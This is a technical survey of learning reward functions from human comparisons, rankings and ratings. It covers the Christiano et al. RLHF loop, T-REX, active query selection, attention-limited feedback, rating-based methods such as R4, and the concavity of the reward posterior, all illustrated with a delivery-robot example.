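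If some weight vector agrees with every answer, scaling it up always brings the likelihood closer to 1 but never to a maximum. The fit therefore needs a prior or a penalty to keep the weights finite, as it did with a single demonstration. The formula also assumes that people compare sums of rewards, and a later section contrasts this with a model in which they compare regret.

### The training loop

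The trajectories have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is the policy that the learner is training:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. A program picks pairs of short clips from these trajectories, and a person says which clip in each pair is better.
3. The learner fits the reward function to all the answers so far by minimising the cross-entropy loss.
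4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward, and the loop starts again.

Earlier researchers had used versions of this loop on small problems with hand-written features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled it up to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to judge a pair. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers per task were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers per game. The policy never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a policy trained on the game's score by ordinary reinforcement learning, because people gave credit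 for any progress towards overtaking a car. Each task had only one run with human answers, so the differences between tasks may be partly luck.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Comparisons suit this task because nobody can easily demonstrate a backflip with that body.

Repeating the loop matters because a changing policy reaches situations that the earlier comparisons did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, a 2025 paper on choosing queries, still presents this loop as the standard formulation of RLHF. Direct preference optimisation, which a later section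 covers, drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

### Ranking poor demonstrations

Comparisons can also correct a reward inferred from poor demonstrations. Suppose the delivery robot's owner, whose weights are (1, −1), is clumsy with the controls and demonstrates routes B, C and D once each, but never A. One of the three trips delivers the parcel and two cross the flowerbed. Maximum entropy IRL matches these counts with weights of about (−0.69, 0.69), which make D the best route and A the worst. If the owner also ranks B and C above D, the ranking pushes w₁ up and w₂ down, because the returns of B and D differ by w₁ and those of C and D differ by −w₂. Route A then has the highest reward, although the owner never demonstrated it.

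*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method built on this idea. T-REX takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best, cuts them into shorter clips, and assumes that a clip from a better demonstration is better than a clip from a worse one. That assumption is often false for a particular pair, but labeling clips this way turns a dozen demonstrations into thousands of training examples. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before. After fitting the reward, T-REX trains a policy on it with no further human input.

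Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game they used twelve demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs, ranked by the demonstrations' true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero, where it scored zero and the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration and less than one for GAIL, the adversarial imitation method. These figures are from the best of three training runs.

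A policy can score highly even when the inferred reward is inaccurate. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored over 32,000 when the best demonstration scored 800, but its predicted returns tracked the true ones poorly. The policy had learned a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The results in Breakout and four other games are better evidence that the inferred reward was right, because the predicted returns stayed accurate for play much better than any in the training data.

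The ranking need not come from a person. Brown and colleagues got useful rewards for simulated robots by ranking trajectories by when they occurred in a learner's training, assuming that later ones were better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, a blog post on this work, describes a successor called D-REX that copies the demonstrator's actions and then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy. More noise should mean worse behaviour, so the resulting trajectories can be ranked by how much noise was added.

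### Choosing which pair to show

If the owner chooses route A over route B, the difference in feature counts is (0, −1), so the gradient for w₁ is zero. However often the owner repeats this choice, the robot learns nothing about how much delivery matters. The probability of choosing A over D depends only on w₁ − w₂. An owner with weights (2, 0), who doesn't care about flowers, would therefore choose A over D exactly as often as an owner with weights (0, −2), who doesn't care about the parcel.

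So the choice of pair matters, and it gives comparisons an advantage that partly makes up for how little each one reveals. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that a robot is passive during a demonstration but can choose which trajectories to put in a comparison. Choosing them well is called active querying. A common criterion is the expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward function, on average. It can be written as

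information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)],

where H is entropy in bits and the average runs over the robot's current distribution over w. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The term after the minus sign is the person's own uncertainty, or how close to a coin toss the answer would be for somebody with known weights.

The table shows this calculation for the two equally probable weight vectors used earlier, (1, −1) and (1, 1), which differ only in their weight on flowers. The last row compares route A with itself as a check.

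| Pair | P(first) at (1, −1) | P(first) at (1, 1) | Robot's uncertainty | Owner's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| A and B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| A and A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The best of these pairs, A and B, yields only 0.16 bits, because an owner of either type would often give the wrong answer. If there were also a route that delivered the parcel but crossed three flowerbeds, comparing A with that route would yield 0.72 bits. The owner's answer would be just as hard for the robot to predict, but the owner would find the question much easier.

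Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed what goes wrong when a robot chooses questions without considering whether the person can answer them. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a user would like it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally plausible. Asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would rule out half the range if the user could tell them apart, but the two speeds are too similar. A popular criterion called volume removal leads to such questions. With two options, it amounts to choosing the pair for which the user's answer is hardest to predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical trajectories is always an optimal query by this criterion. They think the criterion worked in earlier studies only because the search usually got stuck on some other pair first.

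Each participant then answered 15 questions from each method. Fifteen people did this in two simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also saw the resulting behaviour and preferred what the robot had learned from those questions. The information-gain method also has a natural stopping rule, which is to assign each question a penalty, such as for the user's time, and stop when no question is worth its penalty.

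Papers differ on whether the best questions are easy or hard for the person to answer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. *CLARIFY* (2025) favours pairs that people can clearly tell apart. Both can be right, because a pair can be a near-tie in the robot's estimate without being one for the person. Early on, the robot's candidate reward functions rank many pairs differently, so it can find questions whose answers it cannot predict but the person can give at once. Later, the candidates all rank the obvious pairs the same way, so the only useful questions left are about pairs that the person also finds close.

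There may also be no available pair that is easy to judge, because clips from a single policy tend to look alike. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward and compares clips from different policies. It also trains a second network to predict which pairs people will be able to judge, and rewards new policies for being easy to tell apart from old ones. In tests on simulated legged robots, it needed fewer queries than earlier methods.

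How much active querying helps in practice is less clear. Calculating information gain requires samples from the posterior over reward functions, which are hard to get for a neural network. As a rough substitute, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and asked about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, made calculating information gain practical by tracking uncertainty along only a few directions in the network's parameter space. In simulated control tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than four rival methods and ran much faster. But in *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than necessary gave only a modest gain over random choice, and clip length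 mattered more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a system can also choose whom to ask, since some people will judge a given pair better than others.

### Mistakes and missed differences

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer mistakes as the difference in return grows. At β = 1, they should answer wrongly about once in 22,000 comparisons when the difference is 10. People make mistakes more often than that, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is chosen at random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. Any one answer then adds at most 3 to the loss, whereas a wrong answer at a difference of 10 would otherwise add about 10.

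Random mistakes of this kind are fairly harmless. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX still worked well with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to rank the Atari demonstrations, taking the most common of six answers for each pair. Between 63% and 88% of the resulting rankings were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

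Mistakes that depend on what people notice are more serious. The model reads a near-even split of answers as a small difference in reward, but people might also split evenly over a large difference that they failed to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". To separate them, Xing gives each pair z its own level of attention:

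log-odds of choosing trajectory 1 = η_z + β_z Δ_z.

Here Δ_z is the difference in reward that the person would see after full consideration, β_z is the attention the pair receives, and η_z is a default lean, such as a preference for whichever option comes first. The formula is based on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. In that theory, β_z is one divided by the cost of information.

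Suppose the owner with weights (1, −1) judges the delivery routes from videos. The parcel is in plain view, but the flowerbed passes quickly at the edge of the picture, so the owner's attention is 1 for parcels and 0.1 for flowers. The owner picks A over C 73% of the time and A over B only 52.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit with β = 1 then gives weights of (1, −0.1). The robot would trample the flowers to avoid an inconvenience worth 0.2, although the owner minds the trampling five times as much. More answers would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong flower weight.

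Giving each pair its own β in the fit doesn't solve the problem either, because the answers depend only on the product β_z Δ_z. An attention of 0.1 and a difference of 1 predict the same answers as an attention of 1 and a difference of 0.1. Xing shows that when attention and default leans are unknown, any reward function can explain a given set of choice probabilities, so a bigger network or more data of the same kind cannot help.

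Even if the learner knows how attentive the person was, inattention is expensive. To decide which of two trajectories is better when their rewards differ by δ, with a chance of error of at most α, a learner needs at least

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

answers. For a 5% chance of error and a difference of 1, the bound is 4 answers at an attention of 1 and 324 at an attention of 0.1. Active querying could make things worse here. A robot that looks for the least predictable answers will be drawn to pairs that people judge almost at random, and these answers contain almost no information about the reward.

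Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with three items, X, Y and Z, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. People choose X over Y 60% of the time, X over Z 60% of the time, and Y over Z 88% of the time, because the flaw in Z is obvious next to Y but not next to X. The majority is right about every pair. But in a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of X over Z must equal the log-odds of X over Y plus those of Y over Z, so X should beat Z more often than Y does. X actually beats Z less often, so no set of scores matches all three percentages. With Z's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for X and 1.11 for Y, which puts the best item second.

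Xing measured this failure to add up in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce was 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This is decent evidence against a single score per model, but the misfit is small, and the evidence weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side. The result also doesn't show that inattention is the cause, because the votes combine many people and many kinds of question, and mixing different tastes can produce the same pattern.

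Distinguishing a hidden difference from a close call requires information beyond the answers themselves, and response time is the easiest to collect. Psychologists often describe a choice with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches the threshold for one of the options. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the rate of build-up equal to the difference in reward and the thresholds at +½ and −½. The average end point divided by the average time then equals the difference in reward, so response times add information that the answers alone don't contain. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of preference strength, based on the same theory.

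In this model, response times can reveal one kind of inattention but not another. An owner who barely glances at the videos stops at a low threshold. With thresholds at ±0.05 and a difference of 1, this owner picks the better route 52.5% of the time, the same as a careful owner with thresholds at ±0.5 and a difference of 0.1. The careful owner takes about a hundred times as long, so the times separate the two cases. If an owner watches carefully but still misses the flowerbed, the evidence builds up slowly even when one route is much better, and the response looks the same as it would for two nearly equal routes.

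Xing's evidence on response times comes from an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, over 31,854 trials. The experimenters knew the true difference in each trial. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave some information about the size of the difference, while a single answer gave almost none. How sensitive people's answers were to the same difference varied sixfold between them, which suggests that a single β for everybody is a poor assumption. Eye tracking helped to explain the default lean. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a shift towards choosing it, about as large as the shift associated with one full step of true difference. But judging angles is simpler than judging behaviour, and people may look longer at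 an option because they already favour it.

A more direct check is to change the conditions under which people compare. Xing calls for experiments that vary how much time, information and AI assistance they have. The robot's owner could watch some of the same pairs again in slow motion, with the flowerbed outlined. If the owner now picks A over B far more often, the difference was hidden before, but if the answers stay close to even, it was probably small.

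## Fitting a reward to ratings of single trajectories

A comparison shows which of two trajectories a person prefers, but the learner can only estimate how much better it is by looking at how often people choose each one. Numerical ratings give that difference directly. Suppose the delivery robot's owner rates route A 4 out of 5, route B 2 and route C 3. Route C neither delivers the parcel nor crosses the flowerbed, so if a rating is a constant plus the return, the constant is 3. Route A then gives w₁ = 1, and route B gives w₁ + w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −2. The owner minds a trampled flowerbed twice as much as a missing parcel. Error-free comparisons of the same three routes would show only that w₁ is positive and w₁ + w₂ is negative.

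These weights predict a rating of 1 for route D. If the owner gives D a 2, no weights fit all four ratings exactly, and the usual method is to minimise the sum of squared errors, which here gives a constant of 3.25 and weights of (0.5, −1.5). If the errors in the ratings are normally distributed, these are also the maximum-likelihood weights. If the prior is also normal, the posterior has a simple closed form, which the next section covers.

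The fit needs a constant, or intercept. Without one, the rating of C has no effect because C's return is zero whatever the weights are. The ratings of A and B then give weights of (4, −2), and the robot would trample the flowers to deliver a parcel, although the owner rated B below C. Comparisons don't need an intercept because any constant cancels when one return is subtracted from the other.

Ratings also need a stable scale. If the owner becomes stricter by one point after rating C, A gets 3 and B gets 1. The estimated weights are then (0, −2), and delivering the parcel appears worthless.

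### From button presses to scores

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing a button. The program learns to predict this signal for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does no planning, because Knox and Stone assume the person has considered an action's long-term effects before approving it. The learned function is therefore closer to a Q-function than to a reward function.

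TAMER can work quickly. *Deep TAMER* (2017) adapted it to tasks with many more possible states. Nine people each spent 15 minutes using this version to train a program to play the video game Bowling, and every program ended up scoring at least as well as its trainer.

In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) used least squares to fit reward weights to scores of whole trajectories rather than single actions. Like fitting comparisons, this requires no planning or transition probabilities. The trajectories can come from any policy, good or bad. Their formula has no intercept, but if all the trajectories are long and the features allow it, adding a small constant to the reward of every state has almost the same effect. They proved that the squared error in the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the scoring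 errors, d is the number of features and n is the number of scored trajectories. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about twice as many scores for the same accuracy.

El Asri and colleagues tested the score-based method on random simulated tasks with 100 states, against two IRL methods that received the same trajectories without the scores. To match the score-based method, Abbeel and Ng's method needed a demonstrator who acted optimally in about 60% of states with 300 trajectories and about 80% with 500. The other IRL method needed 40% and 55%, respectively. It makes sense that these thresholds rise with more data, because random scoring errors average out while a demonstrator's habitual mistakes do not.

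El Asri and colleagues also used scores to train a spoken dialogue system that schedules appointments. Real users had rated 1,734 dialogues from 1 to 10, and the researchers fitted a model to predict these ratings from features such as the number of turns. They used its predictions to score simulated dialogues. The best resulting policy had an average predicted rating of 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a hand-written policy, and needed 4.8 turns instead of 6.5. But its task completion was lower (0.79 compared with 0.88), and the predicted ratings came from the same model that had supplied the training scores, so it is unclear whether new users would have noticed an improvement.

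A similar method in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (2016) produced a reward function that worked for a different agent in a new environment. The paper also proves that finding a policy that produces the most informative trajectories to score is strongly NP-hard, so large tasks require approximate methods for selecting these trajectories.

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) used such rules to teach a robot to grasp objects, a task with no reliable automatic measure of success. The rules selected only some of the robot's attempts for an expert to rate, and the selection changed as the robot improved. The learned reward carried over to a similar task. Daniel and colleagues (2015) modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible model described in a later section, and compared several rules for choosing which attempts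 the expert should rate.

### Grades with boundaries between them

Least squares assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. This is doubtful for numerical ratings, and more so for grades like "bad", "neutral" and "good", which have an order but no obvious spacing. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore learn the boundaries between grades.

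Their method rescales the predicted returns of all the rated clips to run from 0 to 1. With n grades, it places boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, …, Bₙ = 1 along this range. The probability that a person gives grade i to a clip with rescaled return R is

P(i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁)),

where k plays much the same role as β. The product of the two brackets is negative only if R lies between the boundaries of that grade, so that grade gets the highest probability. For example, with boundaries at 0.4 and 0.8 and k = 10, a clip with R = 0.6 is "bad" with probability 0.13, "neutral" with probability 0.67 and "good" with probability 0.20. The loss is again the cross-entropy, −Σ log P(the grade the person gave).

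The boundaries come from how often the person used each grade. If the person called four of ten clips bad, the first boundary goes halfway between the fourth and fifth lowest predicted returns. A harsh rater and a lenient one therefore get different boundaries, and neither has to specify them.

With only two grades, the formula simplifies to σ(k(R − B₁)). This is the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the clip to an imaginary clip with return B₁. A two-grade rating is thus a comparison with a standard the rater has in mind. Unlike in pairwise comparisons between clips, a consistent rater compares every clip with the same standard.

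A rating scale with more grades can carry more information, but only if people use it reliably. One member of White's team rated clips of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, on scales of two to eight grades. Over three runs per scale, the results were better with three to seven grades than with two or eight. With a simulated rater that made no errors, more grades helped on a walking task, where five or six grades worked better than comparisons. On a four-legged robot, two or three grades worked better than comparisons, but adding more made the results worse. White and colleagues suspect that the results worsened because the simulated rater's thresholds were evenly spaced.

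Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, blame uneven use of the grades. Early in training, nearly all behaviour is bad, so most clips fall into one or two grades and the others have few examples. They also found that results depended on k. No value was best everywhere, but they recommend one near 1.

### Ranking one trajectory from each grade

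*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, which needs no boundaries. It repeatedly draws one trajectory from each grade, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its grade.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot, with weights (1, −1), grades D as bad (0), B and C as neutral (1), and A as good (2). The learner draws D, C and A, and its current weights are (1, 2). The predicted returns are 2 for D, 0 for C and 1 for A, so their ranks are 2, 0 and 1. The loss is

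[(2 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)²] / 3 = 2.

At the owner's true weights, the ranks are 0, 1 and 2, and the loss is zero. Whole-number ranks don't change when the weights change slightly, so they give no gradient to follow. R4 therefore uses a smoothed ranking that varies continuously with the returns.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the solutions of this loss are complete and minimal, meaning that a reward function minimizes the loss if and only if it places all trajectories of a higher grade above all those of a lower grade. The proof assumes that the rater grades by the true return without error, that the learner's class of functions includes the true reward, and that the ranking is exact. A second version of the theorem allows small errors in the ranking, up to about 0.45 of a rank when there are three grades.

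The theorem's guarantee is weaker than "complete and minimal" might suggest. In the delivery example, the loss is zero for any weights with w₁ > 0 and w₂ < 0, including (5, −0.1). Error-free comparisons between routes of different grades would leave exactly the same set, and a loss that counted the wrongly ordered pairs would also be zero for exactly these weights. R4 loses the information about size that makes numerical scores attractive, but it doesn't depend on the spacing of the grades.

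White and colleagues' loss doesn't have this property, because the true reward may not minimise it even if every grade is correct. Suppose four clips have true returns of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and a perfect rater grades them bad, neutral, neutral and good. With k = 10, the true reward gives these grades a probability of 0.37. A false reward that changes the neutral clips' returns to 0.4 and 0.6 gives them 0.45. Minimising the loss therefore shrinks a real difference between two clips with the same grade.

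Kharyal and colleagues explain this by claiming that the loss pulls every clip to the middle of its grade (or to a boundary). White and colleagues likewise say that a grade's probability is highest at its midpoint. Both claims are wrong for the top and bottom grades. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the R² term is the same for every grade and cancels, so the probability of the top grade keeps rising until R reaches 1. The criticism still applies to the grades in between, as the example shows.

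In tests with simulated ratings collected in advance, R4 reached a final return of 3,638 on Half Cheetah, compared with 1,746 for White and colleagues' method. With only five runs each, the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). R4 also did better on Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target (−19.9 compared with −39.1, p = 0.04). On a double pendulum it learned faster, but the final returns were similar.

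Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 on six tasks in which the simulated rater graded behaviour during training. The baselines were White and colleagues' method and three methods that learn from comparisons, each of which received as many comparisons as R4 received ratings. The table shows the average final return on each task.

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
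| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

The advantage over comparisons is large on most tasks, and very large for the humanoid. The advantage for the walking Walker is less certain, because the reported p-value of 0.005 seems too small for a difference of 110 with so few runs and so much variation. The test may have counted episodes from the same run as independent. Kharyal and colleagues also claim that R4 learned significantly faster than all its rivals on three tasks, but the p-values in their appendix support this only for the humanoid.

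These tests favour ratings in one respect, because the simulated rater made no errors and could sort early clips into as many as 17 grades. An error-free rating on that scale can provide about four bits of information, compared with one for a comparison. On the other hand, a person would have to watch twice as many clips to make as many comparisons as ratings.

R4 also outperformed White and colleagues' earlier loss when real people gave the ratings. Eight participants rated clips of Reacher, Hopper or both, and Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on 100 ratings from each person for each task. The average final return on Hopper was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the earlier loss. On Reacher, the returns were −27.7 and −44.6. The study did not include a comparison-based method, so it does not show that ratings are better than comparisons.

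### Drifting standards and different raters

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, so that the same behaviour earns less approval later, but they did not test this. If they are right, the resulting error is worse than random error because it grows as the program improves. A learner that treats early and late scores alike would underestimate how much better the later behaviour is.

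Rose and colleagues varied a simulated rater's thresholds to represent differences in people's standards. They set the top of the scale for Cheetah at a return of 15, 20, 25 or 30 and divided the scale evenly into grades. White and colleagues' formula worked best with a top of 25 when there were two grades and 20 when there were six. A variant based on the distance from the middle of each grade was more stable. This preliminary study compared fixed standards and did not test a rater whose standards change during training.

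People also use scales differently. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study could choose how many grades to use, and they chose between 4 and 12. They could also extend the scale downwards if they saw a clip worse than any before it. Some gave a particular grade to only one clip. Since R4 draws one trajectory from every grade, that clip appears in every draw, and a mistake in grading it would have an outsized effect.

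Participants often gave different grades to clips with similar returns under the task's built-in reward. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people care about things the built-in reward leaves out. Inconsistent rating could explain it equally well, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart unless people rate the same clip twice.

Pooling ratings from people who use the scale differently can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a lenient neighbour gives route C a 5, while the owner gives A a 4 and B a 2. Fitting all three ratings together gives an intercept of 5 and weights of (−1, −2), which penalize delivering the parcel. Giving each rater a separate intercept solves this, but each rater must then rate at least two routes before their ratings provide any information about the weights. Separate reward models also work, but they need enough ratings from each person.

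Comparisons avoid this problem, because a lenient person is lenient about both trajectories, but they don't help if people want different things. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes an experiment by Dumoulin and colleagues in which one rater prefers short texts and another prefers long ones. A model that treats their pooled comparisons as coming from one person behaves very differently from a model that allows for two. Dumoulin and colleagues fitted a separate model for each rater. This worked on synthetic data, but they did not show that it works on larger problems.

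Coarse scales seem to be less of a problem than drift. El Asri and colleagues rounded their simulated scores to whole numbers from 0 to 10. This adds a variance of about 1/12, while they assumed a variance of 1 for the expert's other errors. Rounding loses much more information when there are only two or three grades, or when most behaviour falls within one grade.

A method can also handle random errors if it is designed for them. Kharyal and colleagues show that with noisy grades, their loss is lowest when a trajectory's rank equals the average grade people would give it. The order is then correct as long as better trajectories get higher grades on average. (Their calculation ignores how the errors affect which trajectories R4 draws.) When they moved some of the grades up or down by one in a double pendulum test, R4 did about as well with 80% of the grades moved as White and colleagues'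 method did with 10%. Neither result covers a rater who systematically prefers worse behaviour, or whose standards rise during training.

Another approach is to turn scores into comparisons. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ask for scores from 0 to 10 and assume that the trajectory with the higher score in each pair is better. Three hundred scores produce up to 44,850 pairs, but these aren't independent, since one wrong score affects all 299 pairs that include it. To allow for errors, Liu and colleagues soften each pair's label according to the gap between the scores. With their settings, a gap of 5 points counts as 99% certain and a gap of half a point as 92% certain. The 92% seems too high, given that they expect people to give only approximate scores to similar trajectories. The softened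 labels still did better than ordinary ones on both test tasks at the lower of two noise levels, and on one task at the higher level.

Liu and colleagues' interface may be a better remedy for drift than their formula. When a person scores a new trajectory, the screen shows four earlier ones with their scores, two with the closest predicted returns and two with the most similar movements. This makes each rating partly a comparison, which keeps the scale consistent. The person can also revise the old scores or skip the new trajectory. In a small test with real users, about 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated robot arm to press a button.

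### Whether comparing is easier or more reliable

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores partly because they found comparisons easier for people to provide in some tasks. They also found that comparisons worked much better than exact scores on simulated robots, even though these scores contained no human error. They thought this was probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which made the scores hard to fit. Neither R4 nor White and colleagues' method fits the raw numbers, so this result isn't evidence against them.

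White and colleagues tested the claim about effort directly. Twenty people without experience of the tasks each trained one of three simulated robots by spending 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. They found comparing clips more demanding and discouraging than rating them, and felt they had done the task better with ratings, but they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparing because it was more of a challenge.

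Participants gave 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. The gap was widest for Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips were often very similar. Choosing less similar pairs might therefore make comparisons faster. Each comparison covers two clips, so participants judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating.

The robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. White and colleagues found a more consistent advantage for ratings among the three best participants on each task, but this is weak evidence because they chose those participants by their results. The study used only two grades, "good" and "bad", so it shows little about the effort of using a finer scale. Kharyal and colleagues let people choose finer scales and found a low average workload of 2.05 out of 7, but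 they did not ask anyone to make comparisons.

The evidence that rating takes less effort is reasonable when the scale has two grades, but it doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable. White and colleagues measured effort, speed and the robots' final performance, not how often people contradicted themselves. A more direct test would have the same people rate and compare the same clips on two days, and count how often the order of a pair reversed between days under each method.

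One clear advantage of ratings is that a person can mark both clips as bad. In *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) use this information by penalising a policy for resembling poorly rated behaviour, most heavily for the lowest grade. But clips with the same grade remain unordered, and near the end of training most clips may be good. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, to find roughly the right behaviour quickly, and then using comparisons to refine it.

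## The shape of the posterior over rewards

The methods described so far mostly produce the single reward function that fits the data best. How well that function represents the other plausible ones depends on the shape of the posterior. If the posterior has one peak, hill climbing can find it from any starting point, and the mean usually lies close by. If it has several peaks, hill climbing can stop at a minor one, and the mean can fall between them, on a reward function that fits the data poorly.

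Checking whether the logarithm of the posterior is concave often settles how many peaks the posterior has. A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. A concave function can't have two separate peaks, because the graph would have to dip below the line between them. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior is the log prior plus the log-likelihood of each piece of data, minus a constant. A sum of concave functions is concave, and the log of a standard normal prior, −w²/2 plus a constant, is strictly concave. With this prior, the posterior therefore has exactly one peak whenever every log-likelihood is concave.

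### Ratings with normal errors

Numerical ratings are the easiest case. Suppose that each rating, after subtracting the owner's constant, is the return w · f plus a normally distributed error with variance s². With a standard normal prior on each weight, the log posterior is

−½ w · w − Σ (yᵢ − w · fᵢ)² / (2s²) + constant,

where yᵢ is the i-th rating and fᵢ holds the feature counts of the trajectory. This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is itself a normal distribution. Completing the square gives its precision matrix Λ, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and its mean m:

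Λ = I + Σ fᵢfᵢᵀ / s² and m = Λ⁻¹ Σ fᵢyᵢ / s².

The owner rated route A 4, route B 2 and route C 3. Assume the constant is known to be 3 and the error variance is 1. Subtracting the constant from the ratings leaves 1, −1 and 0. Λ has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the posterior mean is (0.2, −0.6), with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.77. Least squares gave (1, −2) for the same ratings. The prior pulls the estimate most of the way to zero because three ratings with errors this large are weak evidence.

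The ratings do not appear in Λ, so before the owner rates anything, the robot can calculate how uncertain it will be afterwards. This makes it easy to plan which routes to show. An unknown constant changes little, since it is the weight on an extra feature that equals 1 for every route. If the error variance is unknown, the usual prior gives a t distribution instead of a normal one, with heavier tails but still one peak.

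When people give grades separated by cut-off points, the posterior has no closed form, but it can still have a single peak. In the standard ordered logit model, a person perceives the return plus a random error and gives the grade whose cut-offs enclose the result. The log-probability of each grade is jointly concave in the weights and the cut-offs, so fitting unknown cut-offs adds no new peaks. In White and colleagues' formula, the log-probability of each grade is also concave in the rescaled return if the boundaries stay fixed, because the squared terms cancel. But their method rescales the returns and moves the boundaries whenever the weights change, so it doesn't follow that the log-probability is concave in the weights.

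### Choices from a fixed list

Comparisons and whole-path demonstrations share one proof. Suppose that a person picks option c from a fixed list under the Boltzmann model, with β = 1 and a linear reward. The log-likelihood is

w · f(c) − log Σ exp(w · f(c′)).

The first term is linear in w. The first derivative of the second term gives the expected feature counts under the model, and its second derivative in any direction u gives the variance of u · f over the options. A variance can't be negative, so the log-likelihood is concave.

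For a comparison, the list has two options, and the variance is P(1 − P)(u · d)², where d is the difference in their feature counts. Fitting w is then ordinary logistic regression. For maximum entropy IRL, the list contains every path. When transitions are deterministic, the log-likelihood that Ziebart and colleagues maximise is concave in the usual terminology, though they call it convex.

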